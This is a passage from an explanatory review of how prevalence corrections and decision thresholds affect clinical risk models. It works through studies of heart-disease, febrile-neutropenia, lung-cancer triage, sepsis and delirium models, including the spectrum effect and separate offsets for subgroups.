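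In *Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, Otabor, Hassan and colleagues (2026) tested a version of the correction that uses no outcomes from the new hospital. Their model, EchoNext-Mini, uses an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) to estimate the risk of any structural heart disease and of each of 11 specific conditions. They applied it to 45,878 patients from the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-IV. The average predicted risk of any structural heart disease was 44.4%, close to the prevalence of 47.2%. The predicted risks for the specific conditions were far too high. For fluid around the heart, the average predicted risk was 38.8%, although only 0.6% of patients had it.

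The same errors appeared on the model's own test set from New York, so the move to Boston had not caused them. Otabor and colleagues added the log-odds of each condition's prevalence in the training data to the model's output. This offset corrects from a source prevalence of 50% to the actual prevalence in the training data. About 1.3% of the New York patients had fluid around the heart, so a predicted risk of 38.8% becomes about 0.8%.

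On the New York test set, the average gap between mean predicted risk and prevalence fell from 25.1 to 1.4 percentage points. The shift also removed most of the error in Boston. These results support using the correction to undo the effect of balanced training, if that is what caused the high risks. They are weaker evidence for using it to move a model between hospitals, because Otabor and colleagues did not adjust for Boston's own prevalences. Platt scaling with Boston outcomes did better than the shift for the conditions whose prevalence had changed most. The shift did not change the calibration slopes for the 11 conditions, which ranged from 0.56 to 1.36.

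Radtke and colleagues judged the adjusted prostate cancer model described earlier by its usefulness for deciding on biopsies. They did not report its calibration, so their results don't show whether the correction worked on this measure.

### Infections in children with cancer

The clearest failure involves PICNICC, a model for children with cancer who develop a fever while their white blood cell count is low. Doctors usually admit these children and give them intravenous antibiotics, although about three-quarters have no documented infection. The model estimates the risk that laboratory tests will confirm one. Phillips, Morgan and colleagues (2019), in *Individual participant data validation of the PICNICC prediction model for febrile neutropenia*, tested it on seven datasets from the UK, Belgium and Australia. These covered 1,159 episodes of fever in 555 patients. (The abstract gives 1,159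 as the number of patients.)

The model predicted 48% more infections than occurred, though the confidence interval included no overall error. If this had been the only problem, a lower intercept could have corrected it. But the AUC had also fallen, from 0.72 in the development data to 0.59, and the calibration slope was 0.03, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.26. A slope this low means the predictions contained almost no information. If the model gives one child a 10% risk and another a 40% risk, the second child's predicted odds are six times as high, but with a slope of 0.03 the actual odds would be only about 5% higher.

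Phillips and colleagues tried several ways to repair the model. In one, which resembles the prevalence correction, they changed the intercept according to each dataset's infection rate. In another, they estimated each intercept from how intercepts varied with infection rates in the development data. The two methods gave almost identical intercepts, and neither improved the predictions meaningfully. The researchers also rescaled the predictions with the slope from each new dataset and used an average intercept. The table shows the results of classing children with a risk of 10% or less as low risk.

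| Version of the model | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 13% |
| Intercept adjusted to the local infection rate | 91% | 7% |
| Slope from the new data, average intercept | 97.5% | 2.2% |

Specificity was poor before the adjustments and worse after both. The last version classified only 20 of 1,115 episodes as low risk, so using it would spare hardly any children hospital treatment.

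Phillips and colleagues re-estimated the model's coefficients on the new data and found that many had changed. An offset would not have captured these changes, because it leaves the coefficients as they were. Each extra degree of temperature added 0.57 to the log-odds of infection in the development data but only 0.18 in the new data. The coefficient for haemoglobin fell from 0.18 to zero, and the coefficient for a doctor's impression that the child was severely unwell rose from 0.79 to 1.29.

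### How much error an offset can remove

In the successful tests, the correction helped most where the prevalence gap was large. In *ARMD-Predict*, the five combinations with a gap of at least three points had an average ECE of 0.037 after correction, close to the average of about 0.038 that the other 15 had before correction. The offset seems to have removed the extra error due to prevalence and left the error that these models make at any new hospital. The three better intensive-care models ended at a similar level, between 0.027 and 0.037, although ECE values from different studies are only roughly comparable.

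Most of the remaining errors were of a kind that a single offset cannot remove. The correction left EchoNext-Mini's slopes unchanged, and the PICNICC model's predictor weights no longer fit the data. A more accurate prevalence would not have helped much in either case. The random forest may be an exception, if its large remaining error came from entering the wrong source prevalence.

Researchers have mostly tested the correction with a more accurate target prevalence than a hospital would have. *ARMD-Predict* describes a more realistic test. Before seeing any new outcomes, a hospital would choose which period of past resistance results to use and fix the prevalence and the formula. It would then monitor the average risk and the calibration slope as resistance changed.

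## What does the correction do to thresholds, alerts and treatment decisions?

When the correction lowers every patient's predicted risk, some patients drop below the decision threshold. They no longer get the biopsy, antibiotic or referral that the uncorrected model would have recommended, and a few of them have the disease. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the hospital chose its threshold.

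### Getting a threshold from costs

Suppose treatment brings a benefit *B* to a patient who has the disease and does harm *H* to a patient who does not. For a patient with risk *p*, treatment is worthwhile if the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm:

*p × B > (1 − p) × H*

As Rousson and Zumbrunn show in *Decision curve analysis revisited* (2011), this gives a threshold *c*:

*c / (1 − c) = H / B, or c = H / (H + B)*

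A missed case does harm *B*, because the patient loses the benefit of treatment, and a false alarm does harm *H*. The threshold is *H* / (*H* + *B*), so if a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. The formula does not include prevalence, so a clinic where the disease is rarer can use the same threshold if the harms are the same there.

Harms and benefits must be measured from the same baseline. Elkan (2001) makes this point in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* with an example from bank lending. For a medical example, suppose a biopsy is a burden of 1 for every patient and finding a cancer is worth 10. The net benefit for a patient with cancer is then 10 − 1 = 9, and the threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Counting the burden only for patients without cancer would wrongly give 1/11, or 9.1%.

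The treatment threshold also depends on how well the treatment works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of patients. The drug is worth taking if a patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would be 5%.

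Clinicians often disagree about how to weigh the harm of unnecessary treatment against the harm of missed disease. For ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, the usual threshold for advanced surgery is 10%, but Van Calster and colleagues report a range of 5% to 40% from discussions with clinicians from several countries. A surgeon who uses 5% accepts up to 19 unnecessary operations for each cancer treated, while one who uses 40% accepts up to three for every two cancers.

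The same cost ratio gives a measure of how good a set of decisions is. Net benefit counts the true positives and subtracts the false positives, each weighted by *H / B*. With *t* for the prevalence, the net benefit per patient is:

*net benefit = t × sensitivity − (1 − t) × (1 − specificity) × c / (1 − c)*

Net benefit is measured in true positives per patient, so a net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven cases per 100 patients with no false alarms. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero.

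### Correct the risks or move the threshold

A corrected risk reaches the threshold *c* when *k × p / (1 − p)* is at least *c / (1 − c)*, where *p* is now the uncorrected risk and *k* is the ratio of the prevalence odds. Dividing both sides by *k* gives a threshold for the uncorrected risks:

*c(old) / (1 − c(old)) = [c / (1 − c)] ÷ k*

Elkan uses this link between prevalences and thresholds to convert one threshold into another. In the running example, *k* is 0.2105, so a threshold of 10% on the corrected scale has odds of 0.111 / 0.2105 = 0.528 on the old scale, or a risk of 34.5%. The patient whose risk falls from 40% to 12.3% is above the threshold on both scales, and the patient whose risk falls from 20% to 5% is below it on both. The clinicians' range of 5% to 40% would become 20% to 76% on the old scale.

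Moving the threshold is useful if staff can change an alert setting but not the model's output. However, the screen will still show 40% for a patient whose risk is 12%, which will mislead a doctor who discusses that figure with the patient or prefers a different threshold. Correcting the predicted risks avoids this problem.

Correcting the risks and also moving the threshold applies the correction twice. This could happen if staff raise the threshold to reduce false alarms and the vendor later corrects the risks in an update. A threshold of 34.5% on the corrected risks is equivalent to 71.5% on the uncorrected risks, so the alert would miss most cases.

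Counting the costs twice is harder to spot when somebody has already built them into the model. Elkan shows that keeping one in nine non-diseased patients in the training data makes an algorithm with a built-in 50% threshold act as if the threshold were 10%. But if a user then applies a 10% threshold to the resulting risks, the model will flag patients whose true risk is as low as 1.2%. Elkan recommends training on the data as they are and using the costs only when making decisions.

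A threshold tuned on local patients may already correct for a model's miscalibration. For ADNEX, Van Calster and colleagues looked for the threshold that did the least total harm among the validation patients, counting a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. With that weighting, the best threshold for a calibrated model is 10%, but they found 6%, probably because ADNEX underestimated the risks. Given its calibration intercept of 0.81, a true risk of 10% would appear as about 5%. If the hospital then recalibrated the model, it would have to raise the threshold back to 10%.

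### Why missing more cases can be the better policy

The table shows what happens to 1,000 patients at the second hospital, where 50 have the disease, assuming that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

| Policy | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag everyone | 50 | 0 | 950 | −56 |
| Uncorrected risks, 10% threshold | 45 | 5 | 396 | 1 |
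| Corrected risks, 10% threshold | 30 | 20 | 101 | 19 |
| Corrected risks, 34.5% threshold (corrected twice) | 11 | 39 | 11 | 10 |

The correction lowers sensitivity from 90% to 60% and raises specificity from 58% to 89%. The uncorrected model finds 45 cases, but its 396 false alarms do as much harm as 44 missed cases, so it is hardly better than having no model.

The correction removes alerts for about 311 patients, of whom 15 have the disease and 296 do not. Keeping those alerts would mean about 20 false alarms for each extra case found, and the stated trade-off justifies only nine. Overall, the correction is worth as much as avoiding about 160 false alarms without missing any more cases.

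The model has the same ROC curve at both hospitals, but the point with the highest net benefit differs. Rousson and Zumbrunn show that this point is where the slope of the curve equals *[(1 − t) / t] × [c / (1 − c)]*, which is 0.44 at the first hospital and 2.1 at the second. The slope is also the likelihood ratio of a patient exactly at the threshold, so an alert at the second hospital requires nearly five times as much evidence of disease.

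A clinician may reasonably reject the policy because of the 20 missed cases, but that is not a reason to leave the risks uncorrected. A 10% threshold on the uncorrected risks is equivalent to a 2.3% threshold on the corrected ones, which is right only if a missed case is as bad as 43 false alarms. It might be for a fast-moving cancer and a harmless follow-up test. The clinician can then set the threshold at 2.3% openly, so that colleagues can debate it. Vickers and colleagues add that the right threshold can differ between patients. Someone with young children may worry most about missing a cancer, while an older patient may care more about avoiding an invasive procedure.

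The calculation also gives every false alarm the same weight. If staff start ignoring alerts when there are too many, the 396 false alarms will do more harm than the table shows.

An error in the prevalence affects decisions less than it affects individual risks. If staff entered 10% instead of 5%, the net benefit would be 15 per 1,000 rather than 19, and if they entered 2.5% it would be 16. Most patients stay on the same side of the threshold, and those who cross it have risks fairly close to 10%.

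Developers can estimate such figures before a model reaches a new hospital. Flores and colleagues propose a version of net benefit that uses labelled source patients. It corrects the patients' predicted risks, applies the cost-based threshold, and weights cases and non-cases to match the target prevalence. They also point out that a decision needs accurate risks only around the threshold. If the second hospital's prevalence could be between 3% and 8%, a 10% threshold could correspond to an uncorrected risk of 47% at the lowest prevalence and 24% at the highest. The model would therefore have to be well calibrated between 24% and 47% in the source setting, but errors at 2% or 90% would not affect who gets treated.

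### Other ways to set the cutoff

Many hospitals and developers choose cutoffs without stating how they weigh missed cases against false alarms. The next table shows the results of applying five cutoff rules to the same 1,000 patients. The figures are new calculations from the running example.

| Rule | Cutoff, corrected risk | Same cutoff, uncorrected risk | Cases found | False alarms | Does correcting the risks change whom the rule flags? |
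|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm | 10% | 34.5% | 30 | 101 | Yes |
| Find 90% of cases | 2.3% | 10% | 45 | 396 | No |
| 35% of flagged patients have the disease | 20% | 54% | 20 | 36 | Yes |
| 50 alerts per 1,000 patients | 21% | 56% | 18 | 32 | No |
| Highest F1 score | 19% | 52% | 21 | 40 | Only if staff do not retune the cutoff locally |

**Fixed sensitivity.** Developers use labelled source patients to find the cutoff that gives the desired sensitivity, and under prior shift that sensitivity is the same at any prevalence. In the running example, correcting the risks changes only the cutoff's numerical value, from 10% to 2.3%. If the software still uses 10% after the correction, sensitivity will drop to 60%. Van Calster and colleagues object that requiring a model to find a fixed share of cancers, such as 90%, has no basis in decision theory,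 because the threshold needed depends on specificity and prevalence. In the example, the 90% target implies that a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm at the first hospital and 43 times as bad at the second.

They make a similar objection to the Youden index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one). Choosing the cutoff that maximises it amounts to using the prevalence as the threshold, so a missed case counts as more serious whenever the disease becomes rarer.

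At the first hospital, 35% of patients above the 10% threshold have the disease. To keep that predictive value, the second hospital has to raise its cutoff to a corrected risk of 20%, and it then finds 39% of cases instead of 90%. Staff can find the new cutoff without knowing who has the disease, because the average corrected risk of the flagged patients is the expected predictive value. The uncorrected risks would make the predictive value look too high, so staff would set the cutoff too low.

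**Fixed capacity.** If a nurse can follow up only 50 patients per 1,000, the system flags the 50 with the highest risks, and the correction does not change the ranking. The corrected risks do show that patients between 10% and 21% go without follow-up, although the stated costs would justify it. The ranking can change if one nurse serves both hospitals. A patient with a predicted risk of 40% at the second hospital would rank ahead of one with 20% at the first, but the correction lowers the 40% to 12% and reverses their order.

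The **F1 score** is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and machine-learning researchers often use it when one class is rare. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that for calibrated risks the best cutoff is half the highest F1 score the model can reach. In the running example, the highest F1 score is 0.60 at the first hospital and 0.37 at the second, so the cutoffs are 30% and 19%. These cutoffs count a missed case as much as 2.4 false alarms at the first hospital and 4.4 at the second, although no one chose those weights.

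If staff retune the cutoff on labelled local patients, they will flag the same patients with or without the correction. The first hospital's 30% cutoff is wrong on either scale, since the right cutoff is 52% for uncorrected risks and 19% for corrected ones. The cutoffs that Godau and colleagues tuned on development images failed to transfer in much the same way. Under the F1 rule, whether a patient gets an alert can also depend on who else is in the batch, which is odd for medicine. Lipton and colleagues show that a patient with a 10% risk may get an alert if everyone else in the batch has a lower risk, but not in a large batch where everyone else is at 50%. If the model has no information, the F1 rule flags every patient.

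### When an uncorrected model does net harm

A model does net harm if its decisions have a lower net benefit than treating everyone or treating no one, whichever is better. Van Calster and Vickers (2015), in *Calibration of Risk Prediction Models*, used simulations to find when poor calibration causes this harm. Models that overestimated risk could do harm at thresholds above the event rate, and models that underestimated it at thresholds below. The damage was smallest at thresholds near the event rate and in models that discriminated well.

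The running example fits this pattern. At the second hospital, where 5% of patients have the disease, the uncorrected model is barely useful at a threshold of 10%. At 20% it is harmful, with a net benefit of −15 per 1,000 patients, which the correction raises to 11.

Van Calster and Vickers also report that a British version of the Framingham score overestimated the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, which was 6.6% in women and 8.7% in men, and was harmful at thresholds of about 20% and above. An offset could help correct such an error. It would be less suitable for another of their examples, a testicular cancer model that predicts whether lymph nodes left after chemotherapy contain only benign tissue. The share with only benign tissue was 52% in the development data and 27% in the new data, so the prevalence formula would lower every predicted probability. But the calibration slope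 was 0.53, and the model was harmful at thresholds up to 15% because its low predictions were already too low. The offset would have made that problem worse, though it would probably have helped at high thresholds.

A larger test applied 23 published models for acute coronary syndrome, which includes heart attacks and unstable angina, to patients from five clinical trials, in 28 combinations of model and trial. None of the combinations did net harm when the threshold equalled the observed outcome rate, but 32% did at half that rate and 25% did at twice that rate. When the trial patients differed more from those in the development data, 40% of combinations did net harm at both the low and the high threshold.

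The researchers then adjusted each model's intercept for the difference in outcome rates, which is close to a prevalence correction. The median calibration error fell from 40% of the outcome rate to 16%. Net benefit generally improved too, but the adjustment only partly protected against harm. The trials are decades old, and the thresholds were multiples of the outcome rate rather than figures doctors had chosen, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often these models would harm patients today. The results still suggest that using an imperfect model can be worse than using none.

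### Lung cancer patients released without review

Some triage systems use the model's uncertainty as well as its predicted risks. Conformal prediction, a popular method for this, gives each patient a set of outcomes that are not ruled out. For a yes-or-no outcome, the set may contain "event", "no event", both or neither. Developers use patients with known outcomes to set the cutoff for ruling out an outcome, so that the set includes the true outcome for at least, say, 90% of new patients. A triage system can then release patients whose set contains only "no event", flag those whose set contains only "event", and leave the rest for a person to review.

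In *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined how a prevalence correction affects a conformal triage system. Their models predicted death from non-small-cell lung cancer within two years. In that time, 60% of the 420 source patients died, compared with 28 of the 123 target patients (23%). The researchers repeatedly split the target patients at random, using 31 to fit the correction, 31 to set the conformal cutoffs and 61 to check the results. They fitted the offset by matching the average predicted risk to the death rate in the first group, instead of calculating it from the two prevalences.

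These are the averages over 200 splits for a model that used clinical data, with a target of 90%:

| Conformal rule | Patients needing review (flagged or deferred) | Share of patients who died whom the system had released |
|---|---|---|
| One cutoff for all, uncorrected risks | 100% | 0% |
| One cutoff for all, corrected risks | 42.5% | 39.0% |
| Separate cutoffs for events and non-events | 95.6% | 1.7% |

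The correction more than halved the workload by releasing patients, including about 5 of the 14 who died in a typical evaluation group. The usual check, the share of patients whose prediction set included the true outcome, would not have revealed this. It fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, because most patients survived and the system was nearly always right about them. If 23% of patients die, a system that is right about every survivor can be wrong about 44% of the deaths and still be right about 90% of patients.

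The correction is only part of the problem. With a second model, which used features of the scans, the system released 41% of the patients who died, whether or not the risks were corrected. The weakness is in using one cutoff for everyone when events are uncommon. With the clinical model, this weakness happened not to show before the correction because the system released nobody.

Whether the smaller workload justifies the missed deaths depends on how much worse a missed death is than an unnecessary review, which the 90% target does not take into account. About 15% of the patients released under the corrected clinical model died, so releasing them all is better than reviewing them all only if a missed death is less than about six times as bad as an unnecessary review. If it is nine times as bad, the hospital would do better to review everyone.

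Separate cutoffs protect the patients who die, and as with a fixed-sensitivity rule, the correction cannot change their results because it preserves the ranking within each group. With a target of 90%, however, the calibration group must include at least nine deaths, or the system can never rule out death and releases nobody. Calibration groups of 31 patients contained seven deaths on average, and 77% of them had fewer than nine. Li and colleagues calculate that reducing the chance of having too few deaths to 10% would require putting 51 of the 123 patients in the calibration group, which leaves fewer for checking the results.

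The figures are imprecise because there were only 28 deaths in all. The 39% has a standard deviation of about 22 percentage points across splits, and this does not show how much the result would vary at another hospital, because every split reuses the same 123 patients. More calibration patients alone would not have solved the problem. With 61, almost every split had enough deaths, but the system still sent 85% of patients for review. The clinical model's AUC in these patients was only 0.69, so it probably could not separate the two groups well enough to release many patients safely.

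## What goes wrong when the mix of patients changes along with the prevalence?

A clinic where a disease is rarer often has a different mix of patients too. General practices, for example, see earlier and milder disease than hospitals do, and their patients without the disease have different complaints. The correction changes the starting odds but keeps the source setting's likelihood ratios. If the ratios are different in the new setting, the corrected risks can be too high for some patients and too low for others.

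### Severe and mild disease

Suppose that at both a hospital and a clinic, a finding occurs in 90% of patients with severe disease, 40% of patients with mild disease and 10% of patients without the disease. At the hospital, 20% of patients have the disease, and 80% of those cases are severe. At the clinic, 5% of patients have the disease, and 20% of those cases are severe.

The findings of diseased patients are a mixture of the findings in each subtype. Write *wⱼ* for the share of diseased patients who have subtype *j*, and *fⱼ(x)* for the share of patients with that subtype who have findings *x*:

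*f(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ fⱼ(x)*

Dividing both sides by the frequency of *x* in patients without the disease gives the likelihood ratio:

*LR(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ LRⱼ(x)*

The likelihood ratio for the disease as a whole is therefore a weighted average of the subtypes' ratios, and it changes whenever the weights do, unless the subtypes have equal ratios. Here the finding has a ratio of 9 for severe disease (90% to 10%) and 4 for mild disease (40% to 10%), which average to 8 at the hospital and 5 at the clinic. The absence of the finding has a ratio of 0.22 at the hospital and 0.56 at the clinic, where it is much less reassuring. The correction still uses the hospital's ratios of 8 and 0.22 for the clinic's patients.

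| Clinic patients | Uncorrected risk | Corrected risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the finding (12%) | 67% | 30% | 21% |
| Without the finding (88%) | 5.3% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Average | 12.6% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

The corrected risk is too high by almost half for patients with the finding and too low by more than half for everyone else. Hospitals could miss these errors if they checked only the average corrected risk, which is 4.6% against a true prevalence of 5%, a difference most would accept.

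The second error matters if doctors use the model to rule out disease, for example by sending patients home when their predicted risk is below 2%. Of 1,000 clinic patients, 880 lack the finding, and doctors using the corrected model would send all of them home. The model predicts about 10 cases among them, but there are 25, half of the clinic's cases. The uncorrected model gives these patients a risk of 5.3%, so doctors would send none of them home, which is the right decision at a 2% threshold. The correction therefore makes this decision worse, even though it makes the risks more accurate overall. Of the 25 missed cases, 24 are mild. Missing them may be acceptable if the disease is an infection that clears up by itself, but not if it is an early cancer.

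No single offset can correct the risks, because patients with the finding need −2.03 and patients without it need −0.64. The formula gives everyone −1.56. Outcome data would show the problem, because the calibration slope at the clinic is 0.61 and the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.70, whereas prior shift would leave both unchanged.

Estimating the prevalence from the model's outputs would increase the rule-out error. Since 12% of clinic patients have the finding, the Rogan-Gladen estimator would estimate the prevalence at 2.9% instead of 5%. The corrected risk for patients without the finding would then be 0.65%, less than a quarter of the true figure, and the check of the average would show no discrepancy.

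### The spectrum effect

Researchers call this kind of change the spectrum effect. Ransohoff and Feinstein described it in 1978, warning that a study can misrepresent a test by including too narrow a range of people with or without the disease.

The effect can also occur without separate subtypes. Many diagnoses depend on a cutoff along a continuous scale, such as a fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L for diabetes, and measurement error mostly misclassifies people whose true value is close to the cutoff. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* simulates this with an approach similar to one by Brenner and Gefeller (1997). When the average true value in a population falls, fewer people are above the cutoff, and those who are tend to be closer to it, so sensitivity falls. People below the cutoff tend to be further from it, so specificity rises. Across the simulated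 prevalences, sensitivity and specificity varied by 30% and the likelihood ratios changed tenfold.

In this simulation, both likelihood ratios rise as the disease becomes rarer. A positive result is stronger evidence of disease than the formula assumes, and a negative result is weaker evidence against it, so the correction would lower everyone's estimated risk too far. Unlike in the severity example, these errors do not cancel. The average corrected risk would be below the true prevalence, and the check could reveal the problem.

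How researchers recruit patients can have a similar effect. *The spectrum effect* describes a hypothetical test for bacterial infection in people with coughs and colds. In a study that compares infected patients from a hospital ear, nose and throat clinic with orthopaedic patients, the test has a sensitivity and specificity of 97%. In the general population, it has a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. For a general practice where 10% of such patients have a bacterial infection, the first pair of figures gives a 78% chance of infection after a positive test and the second gives 50%. Both calculations use the right prevalence. (The contrast may be overstated. The same simulation gives a specificity of 95% at a prevalence of 20%, and specificity should be higher still at 10%. With 95%, the second figure would be 62%.)

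Real tests behave this way fairly often. In eight of the 23 meta-analyses of test accuracy mentioned earlier, accuracy changed significantly with prevalence. Specificity was lower at higher prevalence in all eight, but sensitivity changed significantly in only two. This suggests that settings often differ mainly in their patients without the disease.

One of the largest changes was in the accuracy of CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Between the study with the lowest prevalence (25%) and the one with the highest (82%), the estimated sensitivity rose from 69% to 98% and the specificity fell from 97% to 58%. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan fell from about 25 to 2.4. Suppose a doctor works where 30% of patients with suspected embolism have one. After a positive scan, a likelihood ratio from a study with a similar prevalence gives a risk of 89%, while one from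 a study with a prevalence of 57% gives 73%, even though the doctor enters 30% both times.

The average effect is much smaller. Pooled across the meta-analyses, the log-odds of specificity fell by 0.02 for each percentage point of prevalence. For a test with 90% specificity at a prevalence of 20%, this implies a specificity of about 92.4% at a prevalence of 5%. If sensitivity did not change, the likelihood ratio of a positive result would be about 1.3 times as high. That is an increase of 0.27 on the log-odds scale, about a sixth the size of the offset for the same change in prevalence. For a typical test, then, the correction would still do more good than harm, but an average over 23 meta-analyses is little help in judging a particular model.

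Whatever changes the prevalence, such as a change in referral patterns, can also change the kind of patient in each group. Prevalence itself does not cause these changes.

### Sepsis alerts when COVID-19 arrived

Few signs are specific to one disease, so the mix of patients without the disease also matters. *The spectrum effect* gives the example of B-type natriuretic peptide, a blood marker for heart failure that may also be high in patients with kidney failure or high blood pressure in the lungs. If a clinic sees more patients with kidney failure, a high value becomes weaker evidence of heart failure, even if heart failure is as common as before.

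Something similar may have happened to sepsis models in early 2020. Many US hospitals use the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial product, to alert staff to sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The University of Michigan switched off the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported that there were too many. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

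| | Three weeks before first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients in hospital | 10,159 | 6,634 | −35% |
| Alerts per day | 953 | 1,363 | +43% |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% | more than doubled |

Part of the rise in the share of patients with alerts came from cancelled operations, which removed many fairly healthy patients. But even if none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, their absence would have raised the share to only 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). That is less than half of the rise, so the rest must come from patients who were sicker or had different illnesses.

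Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, so the alerts may have been right. Whether a COVID-19 patient counts as diseased also depends on the definition of sepsis. In *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023) found that the virus caused sepsis in 28.2% of admissions with a positive coronavirus test at five Massachusetts hospitals. If the model's target is any sepsis, both the prevalence and the variety of cases rose. If the target is bacterial sepsis, which many hospital protocols are designed to treat, most of these patients belong in the non-diseased group.

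To illustrate the second case, suppose that 7% of a hospital's patients have bacterial sepsis, and that the model alerts for 60% of them and 5% of other patients. About 9% of all patients then have an alert, and 47% of those have bacterial sepsis. Now suppose that COVID-19 patients come to make up a fifth of the patients without bacterial sepsis, and the model alerts for 40% of them. The false-alarm rate rises from 5% to 12%, so only 27% of patients with an alert have bacterial sepsis. The prevalence of bacterial sepsis is still 7%, so a prevalence correction has an offset of zero and doesn't change the model's predictions.

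Staff would do worse if they estimated the prevalence from the alerts. The share of patients with an alert has risen to 15%, so the Rogan-Gladen estimator would give a prevalence of 19%. Correcting for that prevalence would raise the estimated risk for a patient with an alert from 47% to 74%, when it should fall to 27%.

### Sedation and screening in intensive care

Hospital policies can also change what a finding means. PRE-DELIRIC is a Dutch model that predicts delirium, a state of acute confusion, in intensive-care patients. It uses ten predictors from the first 24 hours, including age, severity of illness, infection, sedation and morphine. In *Recalibration of the Delirium Prediction Model for ICU Patients (PRE-DELIRIC)* (2014), van den Boogaard, Schoonhoven and colleagues tested it on 1,824 patients in eight intensive-care units in six countries.

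The share of patients who developed delirium ranged from 12% in Canberra to 39% in Stockholm, and all ten predictors differed significantly between units. Staff sedated 16% of patients in Madrid and 82% in Brisbane, yet only 13% of Brisbane's patients developed delirium. Sedation may strongly predict delirium in a unit that sedates only the most agitated or seriously ill patients, but it reveals little about a patient's risk in a unit that sedates nearly everyone.

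The model's AUC was 0.77, compared with 0.85 in the Netherlands. Van den Boogaard and colleagues tried one new intercept for all the units, then a separate intercept for each, but neither gave good calibration. Their final version multiplied every coefficient by 0.47 and also changed the intercept. This lowers an original risk of 90% to 50% and one of 50% to 26%, while a risk of 10% stays at about 11%. Changing only the intercept by enough to lower 90% to 50% would also have lowered 10% to 1.2%.

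The reason for the change is less certain. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) lists the delirium model as a case where admission policies and sedation protocols could explain the poor calibration. Van den Boogaard and colleagues suggested the same possible explanation but collected no data that could test it. They also noted that the model had slightly overestimated risks in the Netherlands.

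Some of the variation in prevalence may have come from the screening. Nurses were supposed to test patients for delirium at least twice a day, but the average share of tests they completed ranged from 61% in one unit to 100% in another. In Brisbane, the nurses' results agreed poorly with an expert's (a Cohen's kappa of 0.29, where 1 is perfect agreement). A unit that misses cases will report too low a prevalence, and a model corrected to match that figure will predict risks that are too low.

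Swaminathan and colleagues describe similar problems with a model for prostate cancer. Its developers used data from a period when urologists took six tissue samples per biopsy, but urologists later took twelve. More samples find more cancers, so the recorded prevalence can rise without any change in the men. The original trial also asked every participant about family history, whereas clinicians in ordinary practice may record it only when a relative had an aggressive cancer, which makes it a stronger predictor in their records. An offset could allow for the extra cancers but not for the stronger effect of family history.

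The delirium model's flatter slope seems to persist. Papadopoulou, Cowan and colleagues (2025), in *Validation of PREdiction of DELIRium in ICu patients (PRE-DELIRIC) model*, tested the original and recalibrated versions on 3,312 admissions in Cambridge, 33% of which involved delirium. The original had a calibration slope of 0.42, close to the earlier 0.47, and the recalibrated version had a slope of 0.91. The recalibrated version still underestimated risk for many patients, particularly those with liver disease. This points to another limit of a single offset, since different groups of patients may need different ones.

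### Separate offsets for subgroups

*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) simulates a new COVID-19 variant that is more dangerous to older people. In the source data, 40% of older people and 40% of younger people test positive. In the target data, 80% of older people and 50% of younger people do. If the two groups are equally large, the overall prevalence rises to 65%. A single offset then multiplies everyone's odds by 2.8, but the correct factors are 6 for older people and 1.5 for younger people.

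| Risk before correction | One offset for everyone | Older person, own offset | Younger person, own offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 40% | 14% |
| 40% | 65% | 80% | 50% |
| 70% | 87% | 93% | 78% |

With a single offset, the predicted risks are too low for older people and too high for younger ones. The errors cancel out in the average, so staff would have to check each age group separately to notice them.

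The remedy, already described for age groups, is to give each subgroup *g* an offset based on its own old and new prevalence:

*logit p′ = logit p − logit s(g) + logit t(g)*

*Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (Tasche, 2023) proves a general version of this formula for any number of diagnoses. The formula assumes prior shift within each subgroup. The model must also be calibrated within each subgroup in the source setting, which usually means including the characteristic that defines the subgroups in the model.

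Tasche also shows that if the assumption holds for subgroups defined by age, it holds for any finer division, such as age and sex. If every combination of findings is its own subgroup, the assumption is always true. But staff would then need to know the new prevalence in each subgroup, which is the risk the model was supposed to predict.

The number of cases limits how many separate offsets a hospital can estimate accurately. With 50 cases, a single offset has a standard error of about 0.14. If the cases are divided equally among five age bands, each band's offset has a standard error of 0.32. By this rough calculation, separate offsets are more accurate only if the true offsets have a standard deviation of more than about 0.28, which means that the odds typically differ from the average by a factor of 1.3. The differences in the COVID-19 example are far larger than this. For smaller differences,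 a hospital might do better to use two broad age bands, or to move each band's estimate part of the way towards the overall offset.

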